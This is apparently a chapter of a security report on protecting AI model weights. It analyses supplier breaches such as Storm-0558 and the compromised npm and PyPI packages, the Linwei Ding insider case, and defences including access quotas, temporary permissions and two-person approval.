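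A breach of the identity provider is the most dangerous kind of supplier breach. An intruder who obtains the provider's key for signing session tokens can create valid logins without stealing anyone's password. A Chinese espionage group used this method against Microsoft's customers in 2023.

### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's signing key

When someone logs in, the identity provider creates a token that names the user and signs it with a private key. An email server or other service checks the signature with the matching public key and lets the user in if the signature is valid. The service doesn't have to confirm with the identity provider that the login took place, so anyone with a copy of the private key can create a token that the service will accept for any user.

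In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the main source on the intrusion, links the group to China. Government officials and private security experts carried out the investigation. The group's victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

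The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after a major outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had started publishing the public keys of its consumer and business systems in one common list, but had not properly updated the software that checks tokens to tell the two sets of keys apart. This flaw let the group enter almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

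The group never logged in, so no customer's login policy could have stopped it. Even if a customer required a hardware key at every login, Microsoft's servers checked only the token, and its signature was valid. Changing passwords would not have helped either, nor would shorter sessions, since the group could write a new token whenever an old one expired.

Customers could at best detect the intrusion. The State Department did so in mid-June with an alert it had written for a log of mailbox access. This log came only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later and couldn't examine the earlier activity, because Microsoft had not collected that log for customers without the licence.

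An AI developer that rents storage should arrange in advance to receive a record of every access to the weights, including access by the cloud provider. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that providers supply such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. Six months can be too short, since BRICKSTORM intrusions went undetected for more than a year on average.

Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, and the group almost immediately tried to get back into the mailboxes by phishing. From then on, any use of the key had to be malicious, which helped Microsoft trace the group's activity.

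Nobody has established how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to settle the question. In September 2023 it named a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure, as the probable source. It soon realised that it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Customers who believed the original explanation had reason to think that Microsoft had found and fixed the problem.

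Microsoft also suspects a connection with a 2021 intrusion but has no direct evidence of one. It believes Storm-0558 compromised the device of an Affirmed Networks engineer before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured a session token and used it to enter Microsoft's network. An AI developer that acquires a start-up can avoid this problem by giving the start-up's staff clean laptops before giving them accounts.

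The group's history makes a repeat plausible. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigators link the group to the 2011 breach of the security company RSA, in which intruders stole the secret keys behind devices that generated one-time codes for tens of millions of users. In 2023 the group could have opened almost any mailbox on the service but opened only a few hundred. A state that stole such a key again might use it against very few targets, possibly including an AI developer.

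### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In 2025, intruders obtained application tokens in bulk from the supplier Salesloft, whose AI chat tool, Drift, many businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google, 2025) reports that a group that Google calls UNC6395 used Drift's tokens to export large volumes of these records between August 8 and at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

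The intruders then searched the data for passwords, cloud keys and Snowflake tokens. Support records often contain these secrets because people paste them in when they report a problem. Larsen and colleagues believe the main purpose of the theft was to collect credentials. If an engineer had ever sent a cloud key to customer support, the intruders could have used it to reach a training cluster, even though the sales tool had no connection to one.

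Employees' hardware keys don't protect against access through an approved application, so they gave no protection here. But these customers had more control than the victims of Storm-0558. They could have limited the records Drift could read, kept secrets out of those records, or disconnected the tool when they no longer needed it.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens for Drift's Salesforce connection on August 20. On August 28, Google confirmed that the group had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen, so those who had replaced only their Salesforce credentials after the first warning had others to replace.

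The theft resembles criminal work, but who carried it out is unsettled. The security company Field Effect reports that Google linked UNC6395 to China and that the extortion group ShinyHunters separately claimed responsibility for the attack. Google's own announcement names neither a country nor a known criminal group. Defenders have to replace the same credentials whether the attacker was a state or a criminal group.

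### Packages that steal from the machines that install them

For years, the best-known attacks through software suppliers involved tampering with one company's product. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) cites Russia's compromise of SolarWinds in 2020 and North Korea's compromise of 3CX in 2023. The recent cases with the widest reach have mostly involved public packages and developer tools. *Google warns of rise in open source supply chain attacks* (Mitchell, 2026) says such attacks take less planning and fewer resources.

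Axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, is downloaded more than 100 million times in a typical week. On March 31, 2026, intruders who had taken over a maintainer's account published two malicious versions, which were available for about three hours. Installing either version gave them remote control of the machine. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Microsoft (2026) attributes it to Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean state actor that mainly targets the financial sector.

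OpenAI was one of the affected companies. Its statement *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated job for signing the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious code. The job had access to a signing certificate, which a thief could have used to pass off malicious software as the ChatGPT app. OpenAI concluded that the code probably had not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until May 8 to update.

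The cause was a misconfigured job. It referred to outside code by a label that the publisher can move to a newer version, rather than by a fingerprint that identifies one exact version. It also accepted new packages without a waiting period.

Criminals did take credentials from OpenAI a few weeks later, through malicious versions of the TanStack package. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* counts 84 malicious versions and attributes them to TeamPCP, a criminal group. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware ran on two employees' devices and copied a limited amount of credential material from code repositories those employees could read. The repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's applications on all major platforms.

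OpenAI ended sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and re-signed its applications with new certificates. It found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials or reached its production systems, customer data or intellectual property. These are OpenAI's own conclusions, though it hired an outside forensics firm to investigate. After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun imposing a waiting period on new packages, but the change had not yet reached the two devices. Because a partial rollout leaves some devices unprotected, the devices of people with access to the weights should get such defences first.

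### LiteLLM, Mercor and the AI supply chain

LiteLLM is a Python package that forwards a program's requests to AI models from different companies, so a machine that runs it may hold keys for several of those companies. Two malicious versions appeared on March 24, 2026. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces them to a campaign that began on March 19 with the compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Companies often run such scanners inside their automated builds, where the scanners can reach many secrets. According to the security company Bitdefender, TeamPCP's software also steals package authors' credentials and publishes malicious versions of their packages, so it can spread from one victim to another.

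SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 organisations were potentially exposed. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but 95 percent of these organisations had been exposed before that, during a five-day collection run. A company that checked only whether it had installed LiteLLM in those 40 minutes could therefore have wrongly concluded that it was safe. SOCRadar sells security products, and potential exposure does not prove theft. The Record quotes an FBI official as saying that TeamPCP's activity as a whole potentially compromised more than a thousand organisations.

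One confirmed victim was Mercor, which recruits people whose work AI companies use to train and test their models. The group Lapsus$ claims to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, but VPNCentral's *Mercor confirms cyberattack tied to LiteLLM compromise* says the company has confirmed only the attack and its connection to LiteLLM. TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* reports that the stolen data may include 939 gigabytes of source code, as well as video interviews and passports. A leaked sample contained internal messages and recordings of contractors working with AI systems.

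If the claims are true, replacing keys repairs only part of the damage. Recordings of contractors at work can show what a developer is trying to teach its models, which is research know-how that never passed through the developer's network. Passport scans and video interviews could also help someone impersonate a contractor when calling a help desk.

In June 2026, intruders replaced more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Microsoft attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence. The intruders got in through an old maintainer account that still had publishing rights, according to Vega's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). An AI developer cannot remove old accounts from the outside projects whose code it installs, as it can for its own former employees.

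Criminals account for more of the known cases than states do. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* links TeamPCP to 45 of the 132 incidents with an identified actor (34 percent), and the North Korean groups UNC1069 and Lazarus to about five each. Like other counts of known cases, these shares probably understate the role of states. The Record reports that Australian police arrested alleged members of TeamPCP in August 2026, but the arrests do not invalidate the credentials that the group collected. After the spring attacks, Larsen and colleagues estimated that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets might be in circulation, and whoever buys them can use any that still work.

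### Giving suppliers less access

The simplest defence is to replace a supplier's permanent access with temporary access, granted only when there is work to do. A support engineer requests access to one machine, an employee approves the request, and the access expires the same day. An intruder who takes over the engineer's account when no access is active can't use it to reach any of the customer's machines.

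This delays urgent repairs. If a cluster of 20,000 processors, each costing $2 an hour, stands idle for half an hour awaiting approval, the delay costs $20,000, or $200,000 a year for ten such repairs. That is modest compared with the cost of a training run, but the developer also needs someone who can approve requests at any hour. Using fewer suppliers also reduces the risk, though the developer then has to do more of the work itself or depend more heavily on the remaining suppliers.

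Applications that need constant access can have narrower tokens. A chat tool's token might allow it to read customers' names but not their support cases, and might work only from the supplier's own servers. The server restriction helps if a thief copies the token, but not if the intruder is inside the supplier's network. Narrow permissions take time to set up and sometimes break a feature, and some suppliers offer only broad access. A developer can turn such a supplier down, or at least keep secrets out of any system the tool can read.

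### Waiting before installing new versions

Malicious packages often disappear within hours, but large companies install software so often that a short period is enough to reach them. If a developer runs 20 builds a day at random times, and each takes the newest version of every package, the chance that at least one falls within a three-hour period is 1 − (21/24)²⁰, or about 93 percent. The chance is 43 percent for a 40-minute period.

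A rule against installing any package version less than three days old would have blocked the malicious versions of both Axios and LiteLLM. The rule has to cover every machine, including laptops, and the third-party tools that automated builds use. Those tools should also be pinned to an exact version by its hash, since a version label can later point to different code.

The main drawback of a fixed delay is that it also holds back security fixes. Attackers most often get into companies through software flaws, so the delay could expose a developer to a greater danger than the one it avoids. The rule therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes, and someone has to inspect each one before it is installed. If each inspection takes two hours and there are 50 a year, the work comes to 100 hours, which a large developer can easily staff.

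Waiting to install new releases also works only if someone else finds the malicious code in the meantime. Security companies scan new packages automatically, so they would probably still find some of it even if most users waited. But the malicious SolarWinds update went unnoticed for months, and an intelligence service could write a package that behaves normally until it runs on a particular company's systems.

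### Keeping secrets away from outside code

A malicious package can steal only what the machine it runs on can access. Developers can therefore build a program on one machine and sign it on another. The build machine is temporary and holds no valuable keys. It downloads the packages, builds the program and passes the finished file to the second machine, which holds the signing key but never runs outside code. This arrangement would have kept OpenAI's signing certificate out of reach of the malicious Axios version.

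Setting this up takes engineering time, and passing each release through two systems slows it down. The setup also protects only the key. The second machine will still sign a program that contains a malicious package, so the developer has to check each program before releasing it.

Training jobs are harder to separate from secrets because they use many packages and have to read checkpoints. A developer can instead install packages only from an internal collection that its staff have checked, and block the jobs' internet access. Malicious code might then read a checkpoint but would have no direct way to send it out. Researchers would have to wait for any package that isn't in the collection, which is a burden in a field where new tools appear every week.

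Systems that process data from outside need similar limits. They open files from strangers, and a flaw in the software that reads those files can let an attacker run code on the machine. Such a system often has a storage key with far more access than its task requires. If the key can only read one folder of incoming data and write to another, an intruder who takes over the system cannot use the key to reach the weights.

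### Keys that stay in hardware

A hardware security module is a device that stores a private key and signs data on request without releasing the key. If such a module had held Microsoft's 2016 key, Storm-0558 could not have copied it and forged tokens on its own machines. The group would have needed continuing access to a system allowed to request signatures, and each request could have left a record.

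Hardware security modules cost money, handle a limited number of requests and can stop everything that depends on them if they fail. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that they may not be practical for the largest identity providers, but still recommends isolated key storage. A developer that signs a few software releases a day doesn't have this problem of scale and has little reason to keep its certificates in a repository.

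A developer can ask how its identity provider protects signing keys, though it cannot install a module there itself. The board recommends replacing the keys automatically, for example every month, so that a copy stolen in 2021 would be useless in 2023. It also recommends separate keys for each customer, which would have limited the damage across Microsoft's customers. Separate keys would do less to protect a company that is itself the target, because the thief would go after that company's key.

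Another recommendation is to record every token when it is issued and reject any that is not on record. This would have exposed the forged tokens immediately. But according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins cannot do this, and an AI developer's own cluster software may well be such a service.

A developer could avoid this dependence by running its own identity provider, but it would then have to protect the signing key from the same states with a much smaller security team. A better option is to use the outside provider for ordinary work and add a separate check for the weights. For example, the system that releases the decryption key could require a signature from a hardware key registered directly with it. A forged login would then give access to an employee's mailbox but not to the weights. The developer has to maintain this second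 system and replace lost hardware keys without relying on the identity provider.

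## Insiders, false applicants and people under pressure

Insiders don't have to steal a credential, because the company has already given them one. Hardware keys, short sessions and company laptops confirm that the right employee is logging in, so they don't stop an insider who uses their own account. Requiring a separate signature to release the weights' decryption key doesn't help either if the insider can sign with their own key.

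Verizon leaves employee misuse out of its ranking of the first steps in breaches, so a developer that relied on that ranking alone would not plan for insiders. Mandiant, however, traced 14 percent of its cloud cases to insiders. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that developers should put significant effort into reducing it.

### Five ways to reach the weights through people

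RAND lists five human routes to model weights: bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, leverage over the organisation, and access that the organisation itself approves. RAND included a route if it found a real case where the route had succeeded, if most experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public, so the list doesn't show how common each route is. The experts' estimates also varied much more for the human routes than for ordinary digital attacks.

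Bribery and cooperation cover anyone who helps an outsider for money, a job or a cause. Court cases are the main public evidence, but they are hard to interpret because prosecutors have to prove whom the insider meant to help. In November 2025, a federal jury convicted a laser specialist of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign state, according to the US Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted* (2025). Three months later, at a trial in Washington, a former Federal Reserve adviser was cleared of conspiring to steal confidential information for Chinese intelligence agents but convicted of making a false statement to investigators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026).

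Extortion leaves even less evidence. An employee who gives in to a threat has a strong reason to hide it, and one who refuses may tell only the employer or nobody. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence of how often states try it.

Leverage over the organisation means putting pressure on the company instead of an employee. A government might, for example, threaten to withdraw a licence or close a local office. Internal rules offer little protection if the managers who enforce them are under pressure. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. Developers in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets at home would find it significantly harder to protect their weights.

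A developer may approve a partner's or customer's access to its model weights, as in an on-premises deployment. The other organisation's administrators then become insiders whom the developer did not hire, without anyone breaking a rule. Such arrangements exist, but how often they are abused is unknown.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Court documents describe one insider at an AI developer in unusual detail. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, including software for graphics processors (GPUs). His job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported.

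Google required two-factor authentication from every employee, checked each device before it could join the network, logged file transfers and monitored certain transfers for data leaks. The login checks could not stop Ding because he used his own account on his work laptop. He copied text from internal files into a notes application, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors allege that this helped him avoid immediate detection. A system that looks for particular files can miss text copied from them into a new document.

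Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files. The indictment sorts the trade secrets among them into seven categories. Three cover Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, and the machines and software built around them. Two cover its GPU systems, and two a network card that moves data quickly between machines. None of the categories includes model weights. The indictment doesn't describe every file, but frontier weights take up terabytes, so nobody could realistically have taken them as notes saved to PDF.

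Ding had thus taken know-how about building and running an AI supercomputer. A document he circulated at Zhisuan, the company he founded in China, referred to Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The two sides disagreed about how many other people could have taken the same files. The indictment describes access to the trade secrets as limited to employees whose duties related to them. According to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), Ding's lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could open much of the material. Both accounts could be accurate, because even a limited group can be large at a company of Google's size. The formal compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend at ISL3 might have reduced the damage. If Ding's work on GPU software did not require the TPU designs,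 compartments would have kept him out of three of the seven categories.

### Nineteen months before Google noticed

The US Department of Justice gives the following sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading files to a personal account |
| June 13, 2022 | He starts receiving emails about a post as chief technology officer at Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock |
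| October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023 | He stays in China and joins meetings with Rongshu's investors |
| May 2, 2023 | He makes the last upload of the first series |
| May 30, 2023 | By this date, he has founded Zhisuan |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files from China to a second personal account, which Google detects |
| December 8, 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted all copies |
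| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns that he has pitched Zhisuan to investors, suspends his access and discovers the first series of uploads |

The first upload went undiscovered for 587 days, almost five times Mandiant's median for espionage. Google found it by searching Ding's network history, so the company had held the evidence for 19 months without recognising it. If Google had deleted its logs after 90 days, as many organisations do, it would have found none of the first series of uploads.

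Google could have made the discovery three weeks earlier by searching Ding's history. By December 8 it knew that he had moved files to a personal account, but the indictment mentions no search of his earlier activity until December 29. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and therefore after he had signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Suspending his work account on December 8 might not have prevented this, because the files were already in his personal account.

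Google's door badge records were also misleading. On three days in December, while Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance to make it look as though he was at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern. Like many session tokens, a badge works for whoever holds it. Google discovered the deception only when investigators watched the camera footage.

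### The verdict and the question of a state

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors had argued that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

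The timing of the evidence weakened the prosecution's case. The indictment cites a presentation about Chinese AI policy, an application to a state talent programme in Shanghai, and a memo about selling services to government bodies. All three date from November or December 2023, more than six months after the first series of uploads ended.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a theft this serious. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

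The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October, the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

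The courts have so far established that Ding stole AI secrets, but not that a state was involved. He should therefore not be counted as a confirmed case in estimates of how often states recruit insiders. The distinction matters less to a defender, because Ding could have taken the same documents by the same route if an intelligence service had asked for them. The case also shows that a developer can't rely on catching a recruiter. According to the indictment, Rongshu offered Ding a job, which looks much like any other approach to a sought-after engineer.

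### False applicants

A state that has no willing insider at a developer can try to get its own candidate hired. The candidate may apply under a real name and hide the connection to the state, or use a false or borrowed identity. RAND's experts considered this feasible for intelligence services but not for criminal groups, though a developer that checks applicants more carefully than the average technology company should be harder to infiltrate this way.

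A false identity is easier to maintain if the job is fully remote. The company interviews the applicant by video and mails the laptop and hardware key, so nobody compares the applicant's face with an identity document in person. Strong authentication doesn't expose an impostor later, because it only confirms that the person logging in is the one the company enrolled.

Some false applicants may want only the salary. They can work well for months and do nothing a security team could detect, but whoever controls them can still use their access later. If they expect to lose the job, they might also copy data and threaten to publish it unless the employer pays.

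Even good hiring checks will miss someone if enough people try. Suppose, for illustration, 20 false applicants a year are good enough to receive an offer, and a video document check catches 80 percent of them. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. A second, independent check with the same catch rate lowers the chance to 56 percent, and a third lowers it to 15 percent. Real checks are rarely independent, because a well-made forged passport may fool several of them. A developer should therefore assume it will occasionally hire a false applicant, and should limit what new employees can access.

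### Controls from hiring to departure

The most useful identity check for a remote employee is a single in-person meeting. Someone from the company can compare the new employee with the identity document and the recorded interview, then hand over the first hardware key. If each trip costs $1,500, checking 200 remote employees a year costs $300,000. The company should also meet contractors in person, because otherwise it depends on a staffing agency that may never have met them either. It should find referees' contact details itself, because an applicant can supply an accomplice's number. These checks don't expose an applicant who uses their real name but hides their loyalty to a state.

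**Task-based access.** New employees can start without access to the weights, receive it when a task requires it and lose it when the task ends. A waiting period alone would not be enough. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload, and a state could wait as long. Tying access to tasks also limits long-serving employees, though researchers will sometimes have to wait for permission to follow up an idea.

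**Monitoring that staff know about.** RAND recommends that SL3 developers monitor how people interact with the weights, automatically and by hand, and make employees aware of it. Monitoring can't deter a thief who doesn't know about it, though it may still catch one. The developer can tell employees that it records all copying of sensitive files without revealing what triggers an alarm. It should also explain what it doesn't monitor, such as private devices and accounts, because employees who feel spied on may leave or look for ways around the system.

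Monitoring has to cover sabotage as well as theft. A resentful employee with no connection to any state could damage a training run by changing its code, data or settings. Software that monitors outgoing data would not detect this, and colleagues might spend weeks treating the damage as an ordinary bug. A record of who changed what helps to distinguish sabotage from bugs, as long as the people making the changes cannot edit it. RAND's 2024 security levels don't cover tampering, so a developer that follows them has to add this protection itself.

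**Outside work.** Google's employment agreement banned outside work that conflicted with its business, but Ding never disclosed his role at either Chinese company. He pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing on November 24, and Google learned of it 35 days later. A developer could search public company registers once a year for the names of the few people who can copy weights or read its most valuable research. This would not reveal every secret job, but it would help the developer enforce such a ban.

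An employee whose family receives threats needs to be able to tell someone without losing their job. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a programme for reporting security risks, which a developer can extend to cover threats and approaches by strangers. The programme could offer legal advice, contact with the police and, if the employee wants it, a quiet transfer to work without sensitive access. Help with debts may also make a bribe less tempting. Requiring a colleague's approval to copy the weights protects employees as well as the model, because threatening one employee alone then achieves less.

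CISA's testers sometimes got in through former employees' accounts that nobody had removed. If 150 people leave a developer each year and each account takes 30 days to close, about 12 such accounts are open at any time. Closing each account within a day reduces this to fewer than one on average. The developer also has to cancel stored keys that the person created and any tokens issued to applications.

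The developer should also review what the person copied before leaving, going back as far as the logs allow. In the invented example with 63 accounts with access to the weights, a turnover of 15 percent would mean nine or ten reviews a year. If each took a full day, they would take one analyst two weeks. The developer should do the same review whenever it catches someone moving sensitive files to a private account. In Ding's case, this review would have uncovered the earlier uploads before he resigned.

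### Should developers screen by nationality?

Ding is a Chinese national, and some people would conclude from cases like his that developers should keep citizens of rival states away from sensitive work. Critics object that this discriminates against people who have done nothing wrong, drives away researchers and still misses most insiders.

Whether a rule excluding citizens of rival states would miss most insider thieves depends on the share of employees it excludes and how much more likely they are to steal than their colleagues. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, 300 of them citizens of a rival state. If each of the 300 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing secrets in a given year, and each of the others has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the developer can expect 0.3 thefts a year from the first group and 0.27 from the second. Excluding the 300 would prevent 53 percent of the expected thefts,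 although in a typical year none of them would have stolen anything.

This example favours screening because it assumes the excluded employees are ten times as likely to steal as the others. If they were less than nine times as likely, the rule would miss most thefts, and if they were equally likely, it would miss 90 percent. Nobody has reliable figures for this ratio, but it would be lower for all insiders, including those with a grievance or debts, than for those who help one particular state. A limit on copying that stopped half of all thieves, whatever their nationality, would prevent half the thefts in the example without excluding anyone.

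Court records are a poor guide to the ratio because they depend on whom investigators choose to pursue. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reproduces a ruling that cleared Hu of every charge in a case under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that the judge "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved a different country, but that he let the trade secret convictions stand and rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

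People who want stricter vetting reply that states don't approach everyone equally. A government can threaten relatives who live under its control, and it can offer its own citizens a career at home. The US Department of Justice describes Chinese talent programmes that offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring back knowledge from abroad. Supporters can also point out that someone acquitted of espionage may still have taken secrets. Ding's espionage convictions failed for lack of proof of what he intended, but his theft convictions survived because there was enough evidence that he took the files. A company deciding who may copy its weights doesn't need as much proof as a criminal court.

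These are good reasons to consider foreign pressure, but weaker reasons to use citizenship as the test. A citizen of the developer's home country may have relatives abroad, a foreign investor or large debts, while a foreign citizen may have none of these. Ding had lived in the United States since 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before his first upload, so a rule that exempted permanent residents would have exempted him the whole time he was copying files.

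Exclusion could also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. An employee who expects to be suspected because of their origin is less likely to report a threat against their family, just when the developer most needs to hear from them. Researchers who lose their jobs take what they remember with them, and some may work in the country the developer fears. How many would leave is uncertain, but AI companies compete for a small number of specialists and can't easily replace them.

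A developer can instead tie strict vetting to a role, asking everyone who wants permission to copy the weights the same questions about outside jobs, foreign funding, debts and threats. This is intrusive, but it affects dozens of people instead of hundreds, and they can choose work that doesn't require it. The developer also has to verify some of the answers, since Ding hid two companies from Google and signed a false statement when Google questioned him.

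## Limiting and detecting the misuse of one account

Hardware keys, careful suppliers and strict vetting each prevent some takeovers, but a developer with dozens of powerful accounts should expect to lose control of one eventually. In the invented example, the chance of at least one takeover among the 63 accounts that could still reach the weights was 12 percent in a year and about 72 percent over ten years. How much the thief gets depends on what a single account can do and how soon somebody notices.

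RAND's benchmarks address this from SL3 upwards, and each level adds stricter controls to those of the levels below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate machines with few, defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that cannot release the weights |
| Suggested limit on outgoing data | Under 1 percent of the weights' size a year, for some kinds of access | About 5 percent a year over all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
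| Protection against a single person | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | At least 24 hours pass between proposal and approval | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after all the others had failed. By this test, two layers that trust the same identity provider count as one, because an intruder who controls the provider gets through both.

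### Using the weights without copying them

At SL3, employees cannot make extra copies of the weights. Even authorised users cannot read the files directly and instead work through one of three kinds of interface.

The most restrictive kind offers a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed. To fine-tune a model, for example, a researcher sends in data, receives the output of the model's last layer, and sends back corrections, while the weights stay on the server. Choosing safe functions is difficult because one that looks harmless can still expose the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position, which a program could call for every position to copy all the weights.

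Another interface lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data comes out. RAND suggests 400 kilobytes an hour for a server, or 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts. A 2-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight shrinks to 500 gigabytes at four bits, so a thief with one of these accounts would need about 42 years to copy it. The quotas work poorly against someone who controls the identity provider, because that person could use all 50 accounts and copy the model in ten months. Together, the 50 quotas also allow 600 gigabytes a year, far above the 1 percent that RAND gives as an example for the total. A developer should set the total first and then divide it among the accounts.

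The third option is a room with an isolated network, where engineers can do anything with the weights but cannot bring in or take out any device that stores data. A stolen login is useless to someone outside the room. RAND considers this option promising for research that needs the most flexibility, though it costs more and is harder to scale.

SL3 also rules out permanent access, so permissions expire and employees must renew them. If an engineer needs the weights for four hours a week, temporary access leaves the account without that permission 98 percent of the time. As with short-lived keys, this achieves little if the intruder can renew the permission from the same account. Anthropic describes a system that addresses this by requiring employees who need access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission then ends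 automatically.

### When a second approval helps

If copying the weights requires approval from two particular accounts, and an intruder has a 5 percent chance of taking over each, the chance of taking over both is 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05), provided the two takeovers are independent. That is a twentieth of the risk when only one account's approval is needed.

The risks to the two employees' accounts are not independent if one help desk can reset both. If an intruder has a 4 percent chance of deceiving the help desk and a 0.25 percent chance of compromising both accounts without it, the total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0025, or about 4.2 percent. Almost all of that risk comes from the help desk, so better protection for the two employees would barely reduce it. If the developer instead lowers the help desk's risk to 0.1 percent, the total falls to about 0.35 percent.

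Other shared weaknesses have the same effect. One piece of management software may control both employees' laptops, or an administrator may be able to edit the list of approvers. SL5 bans key recovery, which removes the help desk as a shared weakness, but data is then lost if its key is lost.

The 0.25 percent also applies only to two named people. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 20 people to make copies of the weights. If any of them can approve any other's request, an intruder needs two accounts out of 20. If each account has a 5 percent chance of being taken over, the chance of losing at least two is 26 percent, compared with 0.45 percent if each account's risk is 0.5 percent. Both results are somewhat too high, because the intruder has to hold the two accounts at the same time. Even so, a large pool of approvers can undo most of the benefit of requiring two people to agree, and strong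 protection for each account still matters.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard from a non-profit industry task force, recommends enforcing the rule with either an approval process in software or a cryptographic key split between two people. An intruder who takes over the right administrator account may be able to switch off the software process. Neither half of a split key can decrypt anything on its own, whatever the administrator changes. The draft also requires that one of the two people belong to the most strictly vetted group of employees.

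Requiring a second person's approval only helps if that person reads the request. Someone who receives 50 routine requests a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. Careless approval is less likely when there are fewer requests and each includes a reason and the amount of data involved.

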